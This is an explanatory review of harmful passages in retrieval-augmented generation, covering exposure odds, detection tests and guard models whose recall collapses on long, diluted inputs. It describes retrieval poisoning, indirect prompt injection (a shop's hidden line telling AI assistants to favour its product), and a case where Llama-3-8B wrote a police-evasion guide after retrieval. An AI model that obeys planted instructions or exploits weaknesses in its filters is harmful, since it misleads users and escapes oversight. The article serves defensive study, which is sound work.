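# Harmful passages in long retrieved text: risks and filtering in retrieval-augmented generation

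## How retrieval fills a prompt and how harmful passages get in

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents for a question and puts their text in a language model's prompt before the model answers. Without these documents, the model relies on parametric knowledge, the information it absorbed in training, which ends at some date and omits private material such as a firm's own files. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to give a model knowledge from outside its training.

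Retrieval also brings in text that nobody would choose to show a model. A company's document store may contain an abusive customer email. A web search may return a page of bad medical advice, or a page that someone wrote to manipulate any model that processes it. Such a passage usually arrives among many harmless ones, and the user often sees only the finished answer.

### From documents to an answer

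Before anyone asks a question, the builder of the system splits documents into passages, often a paragraph or a few hundred words each, because whole documents are too long to fetch and compare efficiently. The simplest splitter cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or fragments of words) and lets neighbouring passages overlap a little. Tang and colleagues note that this is fast and predictable but can cut a thought off partway through. It can also affect safety, because a dangerous procedure and the warning that follows it may end up in different passages. The builder then creates an index, a data structure that makes the passages quick to search.

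A component called the retriever ranks stored passages by their relevance to a question. Sparse retrieval, of which the BM25 formula is the standard example, matches the words of the question against the words of each passage. Dense retrieval converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares those, so it can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the question. Many systems combine the two rankings, and some add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the best candidates. All of these scores measure how well a passage fits the question, so a page of confident, false advice on the right subject can score very well.

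The system keeps the best k passages and packs them into the prompt. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the whole operation as

r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

where q is the user's question, D_k is the set of k retrieved passages, i is an instruction, G is the language model and r is its response. The symbol ⊕ stands for a template that joins the pieces into one text, so the formula amounts to r = G(instruction + documents + question). Their own system is a plain example. They split English Wikipedia at paragraph breaks into about 20.5 million passages of at least 1,000 characters each, ranked them with BM25 and took the top five. The packed prompt opened with an instruction to answer using only the documents, then listed the five passages under numbered labels, and ended with the question.

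The model receives everything inside the brackets as a single sequence of tokens. The labels show where the documents begin, but nothing in the formula ensures that the model treats the instruction as a command and the documents only as evidence.

Newer systems often let the model decide, as it works, whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues call this agentic RAG. The prompt can then grow over several rounds of search. If k is 10, five searches can put as many as 50 passages in the prompt.

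### Why builders raise k

A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can accept at once, which limits k. Larger windows have mostly removed this constraint, and there is good reason to raise k, because a small number of passages often misses some of the facts needed for questions that depend on several. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested questions that need two to four facts from different news articles, using a collection of 609 articles cut into 6,296 passages of 256 tokens. Across 2,255 questions, the top ten passages contained at least one of the needed facts 82% of the time, but all the needed facts only 19% of the time.

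A larger k closes much of that gap. In a pilot with 50 of the questions, the retrieved text held every needed fact for 14% of questions at k = 4, 28% at k = 10 and 90% at k = 200. When GPT-5 had to give only an answer, its accuracy rose from 58% at k = 4 to 78% at k = 200. Fifty questions is a small sample, and Banerjee and colleagues did not try query rewriting or hybrid search, either of which might find the same facts with fewer passages. Still, 200 such passages come to about 51,000 tokens, which fits easily in the context windows of the models they tested, so a builder would be tempted to retrieve that many.

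Retrieving more passages does not always improve answers. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) tested four models on a standard question set and found that, with a strong retriever, accuracy first rose with the number of passages and then levelled off or fell sharply. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that extra passages helped Gemini 1.5 Pro but did not consistently help three smaller models. In the 2026 pilot, the share of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly while citing every supporting line fell from 34% at k = 4 to 22% at k = 200. A large k is therefore most attractive when questions need several facts and the model handles long input well, and these systems also have the most places where harmful text can appear.

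### Four kinds of harmful passage

The phrase "harmful passage" covers four rather different things.

Abusive language is text that insults or threatens people, such as a forum comment calling the residents of a neighbouring town vermin. Dangerous instructions explain how to do something harmful, such as a hobby page on how to defeat the safety catch on a nail gun. Dangerously false advice may be polite and well meant, like a blog post telling readers to stop their prescribed heart tablets as soon as they feel well. Planted text is a passage that someone wrote or altered to steer the model. For example, a shop might hide a line in a product page telling AI assistants to recommend that product and ignore other reviews.

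*Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) describes two separate forms of planted text. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker adds false or biased material to the source collection, such as an invented claim about a political candidate, and relies on the model to repeat it as fact. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a document and relies on the model to follow it. A poisoned passage can look exactly like false advice written in good faith, but the attacker intends to mislead and may have written the passage carefully so that it ranks highly.

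Text about harm is often harmless. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates "toxic" pages, which promote or enable harm, from "topical" pages, which report on it, study it or try to prevent it. A medical article on suicide prevention is topical, even though it shares much of its vocabulary with a page that encourages self-harm. Whether a passage is harmful can also depend on the request it helps to answer. An and colleagues counted some encyclopedia accounts of famous malware as unsafe because they helped to answer a request for malware, though the same accounts would be harmless in response to a question about computing history.

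### Three different failures

Both the model and any filter may fail to flag a harmful passage once it is in the prompt. Researchers test for this by inserting harmful sentences at known places in a text and counting how many the system finds. A missed passage does not always cause damage, since the model may not use it in its answer.

A more direct failure occurs when the passage's content reaches the answer because the model repeats it, builds on it or follows instructions in it. Measuring this requires examining answers. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 health questions to a search agent with web search on and then off, and the agent's yes-or-no position changed on 46 of them. They inspected those cases by hand and found that the change often meant greater acceptance of risky or unverified treatments, which they traced to anecdotal or low-quality pages. A changed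 position may not be an error, since search is supposed to change some answers, so 46 is an upper limit on the number of harmful reversals in that sample. The count also excludes bad advice that left the yes or no unchanged.

Retrieved text can also make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, even when the passages are harmless. An and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, for a guide to evading the police in a high-speed chase. It refused without retrieval, but wrote the guide when given five harmless Wikipedia passages, including a history of car chases and a paragraph about wartime fighter aircraft. Most of its suggestions did not appear in the passages. One distorted its source, which described GPS trackers that police use to follow fleeing cars, by recommending the trackers as a means of escape. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources is too unlike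 the situations in which the model learned to refuse, but they did not test that explanation. A filter for harmful passages would not have prevented the answer, because none of the passages were harmful.

### The odds of exposure

How often should one expect a harmful passage in the prompt? Suppose that a fraction p of the candidate passages is harmful and that the retriever's k choices behave like independent random draws. Each choice is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all k of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one harmful passage gets in is therefore

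1 − (1 − p)^k

which grows quickly with k:

| Harmful fraction p | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 4.3% | 19.7% | 58.5% | 98.8% |

At k = 200, the largest setting in the news-article pilot, a harmful fraction of 1% gives 86.6%.

The true value of p varies widely between collections. A well-kept company handbook may contain almost nothing harmful, but the open web contains more. The last row of the table uses a figure from Dong and colleagues, who sampled queries resembling those of ordinary users and found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked search results (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. Many such pages are shallow but not dangerous, so 4.3% probably overstates p for seriously harmful material. Mendu and colleagues, using automatic labels, estimated that 2.1 to 4.1% of the pages in three large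 web collections were toxic. Those collections are used for training models, and a search engine may return toxic pages more or less often than they occur there.

The weaker part of the calculation is the assumption of independence. A retriever looks for passages that resemble the question, so harmful passages are common for some questions and rare for others. There are signs of this even in clean sources. Of the 5.3% of Wikipedia retrievals that An and colleagues judged unsafe, most concerned malware. Dong and colleagues chose obscure and unsettled health questions because these are more likely to bring up poor sources.

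Clustering affects both how many questions receive harmful passages and how many passages each one receives. Suppose harmful passages make up 20% of the candidates for one question in twenty, and none of the candidates for the rest, so the overall average is still 1%. At k = 20, about 4.9% of questions in this hypothetical case receive a harmful passage, compared with 18.2% under independent draws. Each affected question gets about four, where independent draws would typically give one. Raising k from 5 to 100 increases the share of affected questions only from 3.4% to 5%, but for the questions with harmful candidates, the average number of harmful passages retrieved rises from one to twenty.

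For a given average p, harmful passages affect fewer questions than the simple formula predicts, but each affected question receives more of them on average. Someone who asks about a fringe cancer cure may receive several bad passages that agree with one another, so a low average across all users is a poor measure of that person's risk.

The formula does not apply to planted text. An attacker can write a passage to match a particular question, and may well succeed in getting it retrieved, because it needs to rank highly only for that question. This is possible even if the passage is one among 20.5 million, which would make p about 0.000005% and the risk seem negligible at any k.

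### Measuring a detector

The usual tool for catching harmful text is a guard model, a separate model that *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) defines as a function that takes any text and labels it safe or unsafe. Three metrics measure how well it works. Unsafe recall is the fraction of unsafe items the guard flags. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless items it wrongly flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged items that are unsafe.

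A guard model can have reasonable recall and a low false-positive rate but still have very low precision when few passages are harmful. On test texts of about 250 words, Chen and colleagues measured an unsafe recall of 66.1% and a false-positive rate of 7.9% for Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model from Meta. If it had the same rates on 1,000 retrieved passages, ten of them harmful, it would flag six or seven of the harmful passages and about 78 harmless ones, giving a precision of roughly 8%. If 500 of the passages were harmful, its precision would be 89%.

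Precision therefore depends on how common harm is in the test material, and published figures often come from material with a lot of it. Mendu and colleagues report a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51 for Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, on 491 web pages selected to represent every category of harm. Precision should be lower on ordinary search results, where harm is less common. Topical pages add to the difficulty. They made up 3.4 to 10.6% of the web collections in the same study, and pages that only report on harm were the main source of false alarms for the study's own detector.

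Like harmful passages, false alarms add up across a prompt. With a false-positive rate of 7.9% and 20 harmless passages, the chance that the guard wrongly flags at least one is about 81%, again assuming independence. If the system deletes whatever the guard flags, most prompts will lose some harmless material. This over-blocking matters most when the deleted passage held a fact the answer needed.

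### A running example

To make later comparisons easier, suppose a system receives a question about heart medication and retrieves 20 passages of 300 words each, 6,000 words in all. Nineteen passages contain ordinary health information. The twentieth includes 60 words, perhaps four sentences, advising readers to stop taking their prescribed tablets once they feel well.

The harmful share is the number of harmful words divided by the number of words examined, which is how Chen and colleagues define the equivalent quantity in their tests. It is 60/300, or 20%, for the bad passage alone and 60/6,000, or 1%, for the retrieved text as a whole. Including the instruction and the question, which add a few dozen words, would lower the second figure very slightly. The harmful share differs from p, which counts passages. Here one passage in 20, or 5%, is harmful, but only 1% of the words are.

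The harmful share falls from 20% to 1% through dilution, as harmless text accumulates around the same amount of harmful text. With k = 5, the harmful share of the retrieved text would be 4%, and with k = 100 it would be 0.2%. Filters can be placed at several points in the pipeline, and the harmful share of their input depends on the placement. When a guard model checks passages one at a time, the bad advice makes up 20% of the passage containing it, compared with 1% of the input when the same model checks all the retrieved text at once.

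## Tests of finding harmful sentences in long text

The most direct way to test whether harmless text makes harmful text harder for a model to find is to mix the two and ask the model to pick out the harmful parts. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) did this with abusive language. Their test has no retriever or user question, which makes it easier to isolate the effects of length and dilution.

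### The listing task

The sentences come from three public datasets, drawn mostly from tweets and Wikipedia comments, and average about 30 tokens each. One dataset covers hate speech (abuse aimed at a group or at someone for belonging to it), another covers offensive language, and the third covers toxic comments, which are rude or hostile enough to drive people out of a discussion. For each prompt, Ghorbanpour and Fraser drew harmful and harmless sentences at random from one dataset, mixed them and numbered them. Above the list, they defined the type of harm, gave a short worked example and told the model to return only the numbers of the harmful sentences, such as "10, 16", and to leave out any it was unsure about.

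The tests varied the length of the list (600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens), the harmful share (5, 10, 25 or 50%), the position of the harmful sentences and how openly abusive they were. Each setting's results were pooled from 128 random trials. At 30 tokens a sentence, the shortest list holds about 20 sentences and the longest about 200. A 600-token list with a 5% harmful share contains only one harmful sentence, so recall in that setting is based on about 128 sentences and could be eight or nine points off by chance, while longer lists give steadier estimates.

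The three models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all open, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They are small and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Llama-3 accepts only about 8,000 tokens, but Ghorbanpour and Fraser also ran the other two at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens and report the same patterns. Their revised version, *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2025, but dated 2026 in Ghorbanpour's publication list), replaces Llama-3 with Llama-3.1 and gives the range as 600 to 30,000 tokens, and its main conclusions are the same.

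### One sentence at a time

As a baseline, Ghorbanpour and Fraser showed each model every sentence separately and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The table gives their results for two of the models. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset and model | Truly harmful | Flagged | Unsafe recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, Llama-3 | 38.1% | 71.1% | 89.1% | 47.8% | 60% |
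| Hate, Qwen2.5 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 70.5% | 58.6% | 31% |
| Offence, Llama-3 | 33.2% | 68.6% | 89.4% | 43.3% | 58% |
| Offence, Qwen2.5 | 33.2% | 46.9% | 77.3% | 54.7% | 32% |
| Toxicity, Llama-3 | 10.8% | 37.5% | 98.4% | 28.4% | 30% |
| Toxicity, Qwen2.5 | 10.8% | 21.6% | 94.5% | 47.3% | 13% |

On the toxicity set, Llama-3 caught nearly all the toxic comments, but most of its flags were false positives. Out of every 1,000 comments, it caught 106 of the 108 toxic ones and wrongly flagged about 268 others, a false-positive rate of 30%. Mistral scored similarly. Some of the false positives may come from disputable labels, since people disagree about what counts as toxic, but the rate is too high for a filter that deletes whatever it flags.

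When Ghorbanpour and Fraser removed harmless comments until half the set was toxic, Llama-3's precision rose from 28.4% to 76.4%. Its recall barely changed, as expected when only the share of toxic comments differs.

The baseline shows that these models can usually catch a harmful sentence when it appears alone, even if they miss the same sort of sentence in a list of 200.

### Adding harmless sentences

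To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences in a list fixed, at values between 10 and 100, and added harmless ones for a total of up to 200 sentences. Llama-3's recall and precision both fell as the list grew. Recall also fell for Qwen and Mistral, though their precision changed less. Qwen had better recall than Mistral on short lists, but Mistral's recall fell slightly less as lists grew.

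The fall in recall means that the models had become worse at finding harmful sentences, since rarity alone does not lower recall. Precision is less informative here because it drops when harm becomes rarer, even if a detector's skill stays the same.

This test cannot show whether the cause is the smaller harmful share or the longer input, because both change together. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's other results suggest that both matter, since recall rose with the harmful share at a fixed length and fell as the input grew longer. For guard models, Chen and colleagues used a cleaner control, repeating one unsafe text until it filled the input, so that the length grew but the harmful share did not shrink.

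Ghorbanpour and Fraser also report that models perform best when about a quarter of the list is harmful, which could suggest that harm becomes harder to find above that level. The finding concerns a combined score called macro-F1. For any class of items, F1 combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful sentences and the F1 for harmless ones. Between a harmful share of 25% and one of 50%, precision and recall for the harmful sentences kept improving. Macro-F1 levelled off or fell because the models flagged more of the harmless sentences by mistake. The peak at 25% is therefore the point of best balance between the two classes, and models found the largest fraction of harmful sentences when harm was most common.

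Harmful sentences usually make up a small share of retrieved text. In the heart-medication example, the dangerous advice is four sentences out of roughly 400, or 1%. The original paper's abstract mentions shares as low as 1%, but its list of settings starts at 5%, and the sparsest dilution test also uses 5% (10 harmful sentences in 200). The trend suggests that recall would be even lower at 1%, but it doesn't show by how much.

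### Counting harm and locating it

In long lists, models flagged about as many sentences as were harmful, but many of the flagged sentences were harmless. Ghorbanpour and Fraser describe this as a gap between calibrating the count and locating the harm.

A model can flag the right number of sentences and still miss many of the harmful ones. For example, if a list has 200 sentences, ten of them harmful, and the model returns ten sentence numbers, of which five are correct, it has missed half the harmful sentences and flagged five harmless ones. Whenever the number of flagged sentences equals the number of harmful ones, misses and false alarms are also equal in number, so precision equals recall, and both can be low.

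The accurate count in long lists is still a real change from the single-sentence baseline. When Llama-3 checked toxic comments one at a time, its recall was 98% and its false-positive rate was 30%. At those rates, it would flag about 33% of a list in which 5% of the sentences were harmful, and about 64% of a list in which half were. In long lists, the flagged share instead followed the true share closely, so the model must have been far more selective when harm was rare. On the hate and offence sets, at harmful shares of 5 to 10%, Llama-3's macro-F1 was slightly higher with the long list than with single sentences, because it raised fewer false alarms. At shares of 25% and above, checking single sentences gave the better score.

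Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that seeing many sentences together helps a model estimate how many are harmful, but provides too little evidence, or leaves its attention too imprecise, to identify which ones. They did not test this explanation, and others are possible. A model that compares sentences with one another may flag fewer of them because a borderline remark looks mild beside a slur, which would not require estimating the total. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also never asked a model how many sentences were harmful. Their "count" is the number of sentences the model listed, averaged over 128 trials, and this average could be accurate even if some lists were too long and others too short.

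Averages can hide such changes in other tasks too. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) report in *The Illusion of Robustness* that when irrelevant text surrounds a task, a model's overall accuracy can look steady even though its answers to individual questions flip.

For a RAG system, locating harmful text matters more than estimating how much there is. In the made-up case, a filter that removed the flagged sentences would delete the expected amount of text, but it would leave half the harmful text in the prompt and delete five harmless sentences. An operator who monitored only the amount of text removed would have no reason to suspect a problem.

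### Explicit and implicit harm

Explicit abuse contains open insults, slurs or threats. Implicit abuse depends on what the reader infers, as in a remark that things always seem to go missing when a certain family arrives. Ghorbanpour and Fraser compared the two in lists of 1,500 tokens with 25% harmful content, and all three models found explicit abuse more reliably.

Their one-at-a-time results show how large the difference was on sets in which half the sentences were harmful. Each cell gives recall for explicit harm, then for implicit harm.

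| Model | Hate | Offence | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 95.9% / 87.7% | 94.0% / 80.6% | 99.5% / 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.5% / 68.6% | 86.6% / 59.1% | 98.2% / 87.9% |
| Mistral | 97.7% / 88.6% | 90.5% / 72.4% | 98.8% / 95.1% |

Qwen had the lowest false-positive rates, but its detection rate dropped the most on implicit harm, and it missed about four in ten implicitly offensive sentences. Llama-3 and Mistral missed fewer, partly because they flagged more sentences of every kind. About 87% of the hateful sentences are implicit, compared with roughly a third of the harmful sentences in the other two datasets, which helps explain why hate speech was the hardest category to detect.

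Models also handle harmful requests better when the harm is explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests stated outright in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens far more reliably than requests they had to piece together from scattered fragments.

Bad medical advice may be harder to spot than either kind of abuse. A sentence telling readers to stop their heart tablets once they feel well contains no insult or hostile tone, and recognising the danger takes medical knowledge. Ghorbanpour and Fraser did not test bad medical advice, dangerous instructions or planted text, so their figures for implicit abuse are only a loose comparison.

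### Position in the text

Ghorbanpour and Fraser also placed all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of a 1,500-token list. The models generally found the most in the first third, fewer in the middle and the fewest at the end. On two of the datasets, Mistral did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that its sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text, may favour the middle. This is doubtful because the window in Mistral 7B's published design is 4,096 tokens, longer than the whole list.

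When 25% of the sentences in the list were harmful and all of them were in one third of it, about three-quarters of the sentences in that third were harmful. The test therefore shows how well models find a dense cluster of abuse, and the results might differ for a single harmful passage among harmless ones.

Position bias is a model's tendency to use information better or worse depending on where it appears in the input. It comes partly from the design of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets tokens gather information from one another. In most language models, a rule called the causal mask limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it, so the earlier a token appears, the more tokens can use it.

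*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this advantage grows from layer to layer. A simplified example with three tokens shows why. Each token spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it, so after one layer the last token has drawn a third of its information from each position. But by then the second token also contains information from the first, and the third contains information from both. So after two layers, about 61% of the last token's information comes from the first position, 28% from the second and 11% from the third. After three layers, the shares are about 79%, 18% and 4%.

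Real models use positional encodings, which tell the model where each token is and often favour nearby tokens. Wu and colleagues found that these encodings partly offset the pull toward the beginning. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds the effect of residual connections, through which each layer adds to a token's existing content instead of replacing it. These connections help recent tokens keep their influence. In the models tested on Wikipedia text of 2,048 tokens, influence peaked at both the start and the end.

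The theory therefore fits Ghorbanpour and Fraser's finding that models did best on early sentences, but it does not explain why they did worst on the last third. According to MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, retrieval accuracy in Wu and colleagues' own experiments was highest at the beginning, fell toward the middle and recovered slightly near the end. The weak result for the last third may come from the listing task's instruction to give sentence numbers in ascending order, since a model that stops writing too soon will omit sentences from the end even if it processed them properly. Ghorbanpour and Fraser did not check for this.

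Other studies differ on which end of the input has the advantage. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested question answering over retrieved material that included images, and accuracy was 45.2% when the passage containing the answer came first, 32.3% in the middle and 28.6% last. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, improved more at the later positions than at the first, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models working on natural text usually recall the end better than the beginning.

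Length may account for some of this disagreement. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that the beginning has the advantage when the relevant material falls in the first half of the context window, and that the end has the advantage for longer inputs. A list of 1,500 tokens fills less than a fifth of Llama-3's window and about a twentieth of Qwen's, so the beginning should have the advantage there. The same paper cites a 2025 study that found only a marginal position effect in practical RAG, where distracting passages lose influence in the same positions as useful ones.

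Builders cannot assume that a model will detect a harmful passage placed first or miss one placed last. Many systems list passages in order of rank, so confident bad advice that closely matches the question may well come first.

### From shuffled sentences to retrieved passages

Ghorbanpour and Fraser say that dilution could let harm go undetected in long retrieved text. That is plausible, but their lists differ from a packed prompt in several ways, some of which may make harm harder to detect in a packed prompt and others easier.

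Neighbouring sentences in their lists are unrelated. Shuffling gives the experimenters control over every variable, but Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge that it could make the task easier, since the model need not follow harm through a connected argument. The choice of harmless sentences could also make the task harder, because they come from the same kinds of social-media argument as the abusive ones, and an insult should stand out more in a page of health information than among other angry comments. The heart-tablet advice should be harder to spot than an insult on such a page, since it shares its subject and tone with everything around it.

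A more important difference is that the instruction told the models to look for harm, defined it and gave examples. A model answering a question about heart medication gets no such instruction and has to focus on the answer. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to this in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They asked models to do ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising, on harmful text that a user had supplied. Even GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro often did the task and reproduced the harmful content. In a smaller test on translating hateful passages, explicitly telling the models to check the text first substantially reduced the harmful output.

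That result cannot show whether the models failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and continued anyway, and users sometimes legitimately need a faithful translation of a hateful text. But it suggests that the listing task overstates how much harm the same model would flag while doing other work.

The small size of the models probably biases the results the other way. A stronger model should recognise more implicit abuse and keep better track of 200 numbered sentences. However, Chu and colleagues found that newer models were not always safer, and that GPT-5.2 produced harmful output more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The 2026 studies that include larger models test refusal, translation or question answering, and nobody appears to have repeated the listing task on a leading model. There is therefore good evidence that recall drops when small models search shuffled text for abuse,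 but the size of the drop in a current RAG system is unknown.

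## Tests of safety filters on long and retrieved text

A deployed system is more likely to use a guard model, which gives one verdict on its whole input, than to ask a general-purpose model for a list of harmful sentences. Guard models are trained specifically to recognise harm, so they might handle long text better than the small models in the listing task. However, Chen and colleagues point out that they are trained, and mostly tested, on short text.

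### Unsafe text hidden in Wikipedia

To test longer inputs, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyNIAH (NIAH is short for "needle in a haystack"). Each needle is a short text, either a request to a chatbot or a chatbot's reply, labeled safe or unsafe in one of 17 existing datasets. They placed each needle at the start of the input, at the end or at one of three points between, and filled the remaining space with English Wikipedia text. Total lengths ran from 256 to 32,768 words. Because the filler is harmless, the correct label for the whole input is the needle's label.

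The main test has 30,400 inputs, 17,600 of them with an unsafe needle. It covers 13 guard models in 15 configurations, because two models can also answer "controversial", which counts as unsafe in one configuration and safe in the other. The table shows seven configurations, with lengths rounded. Safe recall is the fraction of safe inputs that the guard labels safe, so it equals 100% minus the false-positive rate. The last row averages the published figures for all 15 configurations.

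| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 250 words | Unsafe recall, 4,000 words | Unsafe recall, 32,000 words | Safe recall, 250 words | Safe recall, 32,000 words | Unparseable outputs, 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% | 0% |
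| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% | 0% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 92.1% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 86.3% | 54.1% | 36.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 95.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1% | 43.8% | 23.0% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 6.0% |

Average unsafe recall fell by 50 points. About 29 points of that drop had occurred by the time the text reached 4,000 words, which is shorter than the 20 passages in the heart-medication example.

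The guards differed widely. WildGuard caught almost nothing at the longest setting, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B still caught more than two-thirds of the unsafe needles. PolyGuard's recall also stayed above 74% up to 16,000 words, but it flags text readily at any length and wrongly flagged about a third of the safe inputs at 250 words. A few guards, including NemotronGuard V2, improved slightly at the longest lengths.

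Recall also fell with other kinds of filler. In a smaller test with six of the guards, it fell by 41 points with chat logs, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia.

The position of the unsafe needle mattered more as inputs grew. The guards caught more needles at the start and end than in the middle, and for requests this gap widened from about 7 points at 250 words to 31 points at 16,000. For chatbot replies, they caught the most needles at the start at every length. In a prompt packed with 20 passages, 18 lie between the first and the last, so a harmful passage will usually be in the middle, where these guards did worst.

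Filler on the same subject as the needle raised recall by about 2 to 4 points compared with random articles. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the idea of risk active in the guard. RAG passages also share a subject, but nineteen ordinary passages about heart medication may contain little to suggest risk.

### What safe recall leaves out

Safe recall rose by an average of 1.3 points in the published rows, although the paper's text reports the same figure as a fall. The average is small because it combines two opposite changes, so long text does affect how guards judge harmless material.

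Safe recall rose in 11 of the 15 configurations because the guards labelled more inputs, both safe and unsafe, as safe. In the most extreme case, ShieldGemma labelled every input safe at 32,000 words, so its recall was 100% on safe inputs and zero on unsafe ones.

In the other four configurations safe recall fell, which Chen and colleagues attribute to unparseable outputs that contain no valid verdict. They counted each one as a wrong answer, so it became a miss if the needle was unsafe and a false alarm if the needle was safe. WildGuard's recall of 0.1% therefore probably includes many cases where it gave no verdict. In practice, the effect would depend on how the surrounding system handles these outputs. A system that blocks every input without a valid verdict would stop some unsafe inputs, but also many harmless ones.

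The filler was also unusually clean. Before the test, Chen and colleagues screened every piece of Wikipedia text with some of the guard models they were about to test, and discarded any piece that at least one model flagged. This was sensible because stray harmful text would have made the labels wrong, but it also removed the material most likely to cause false alarms.

Unfiltered Wikipedia text is harder for a guard to classify. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to look for unsafe passages among their Wikipedia retrievals, but it produced so many false positives that they added Llama-3-70B as a second judge. They counted a passage as unsafe only if both models agreed, then corrected the remaining false positives by hand. They attribute the problem to Llama Guard's training data, which consisted mainly of model outputs, not documents. A guard that screens real retrievals will probably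 raise more false alarms than it does on SafetyNIAH.

### Separating dilution from length

As in the listing task, adding harmless text makes the input longer and lowers its harmful share. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of 8,800 inputs filled entirely with copies of the unsafe needle.

| How the space is filled | Unsafe recall, 250 words | Unsafe recall, 32,000 words | Fall |
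|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the unsafe text | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

(The averages for harmless filler are two or three points higher here than in the table of guards, but the fall is about the same size.)

At 250 words, recall was already nine points lower with harmless filler than without it, because even the shortest inputs with filler contain some. At 32,000 words, the difference was 42 points. If the effects of length and dilution simply add, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 points lost and dilution for the other 33.

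That split is only approximate. When an input consists of hundreds of copies of one text, the guard has hundreds of chances to detect the harm, including at the positions where it detects best. It has only one chance with a single unsafe passage, so the test with copies may understate how much length hurts detection in ordinary use. But guards don't normally receive such repetitive text, and its strangeness may cause some errors.

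The guards also missed more unsafe content when it made up a smaller share of the input. They caught 73.7% of unsafe requests and 83.5% of unsafe replies when the unsafe text made up at least half the input, but 31.7% and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. The inputs with the smallest shares are also the longest, so this breakdown alone cannot separate the effect of share from that of length.

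Long inputs can impair other kinds of filter much more. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested a filter that has no trained classifier. The filter compares a language model's internal activations at the last token of an input with stored activations from 50 allowed and 50 disallowed examples, then assigns a risk score based on the closest examples.

Ronchetti measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The average AUROC for two small language models fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000. The long prompts had no added filler, and a separate check found signs of the harmful subject at the beginning, middle and end, so dilution was unlikely to be the main problem.

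The stored examples were all short, and activations shift as text gets longer, so long prompts matched none of them well. When Ronchetti compared the same long prompts with longer examples, AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.722. The study has a single author and only a few hundred prompts in each length group, and the short and long groups contain different prompts. Still, it shows that a filter can fail on long input even when the text is harmful throughout.

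A second component of the same filter converts text into an embedding but processes only the first 256 tokens. In the heart-medication example, that is less than one of the 20 passages, so a filter with this limit would not process the bad advice unless it came first.

### From attention to verdict

To find out why dilution lowers recall, Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six of the guard models. They traced the harmful text's influence from the attention it receives, through the score the guard computes, to the final verdict.

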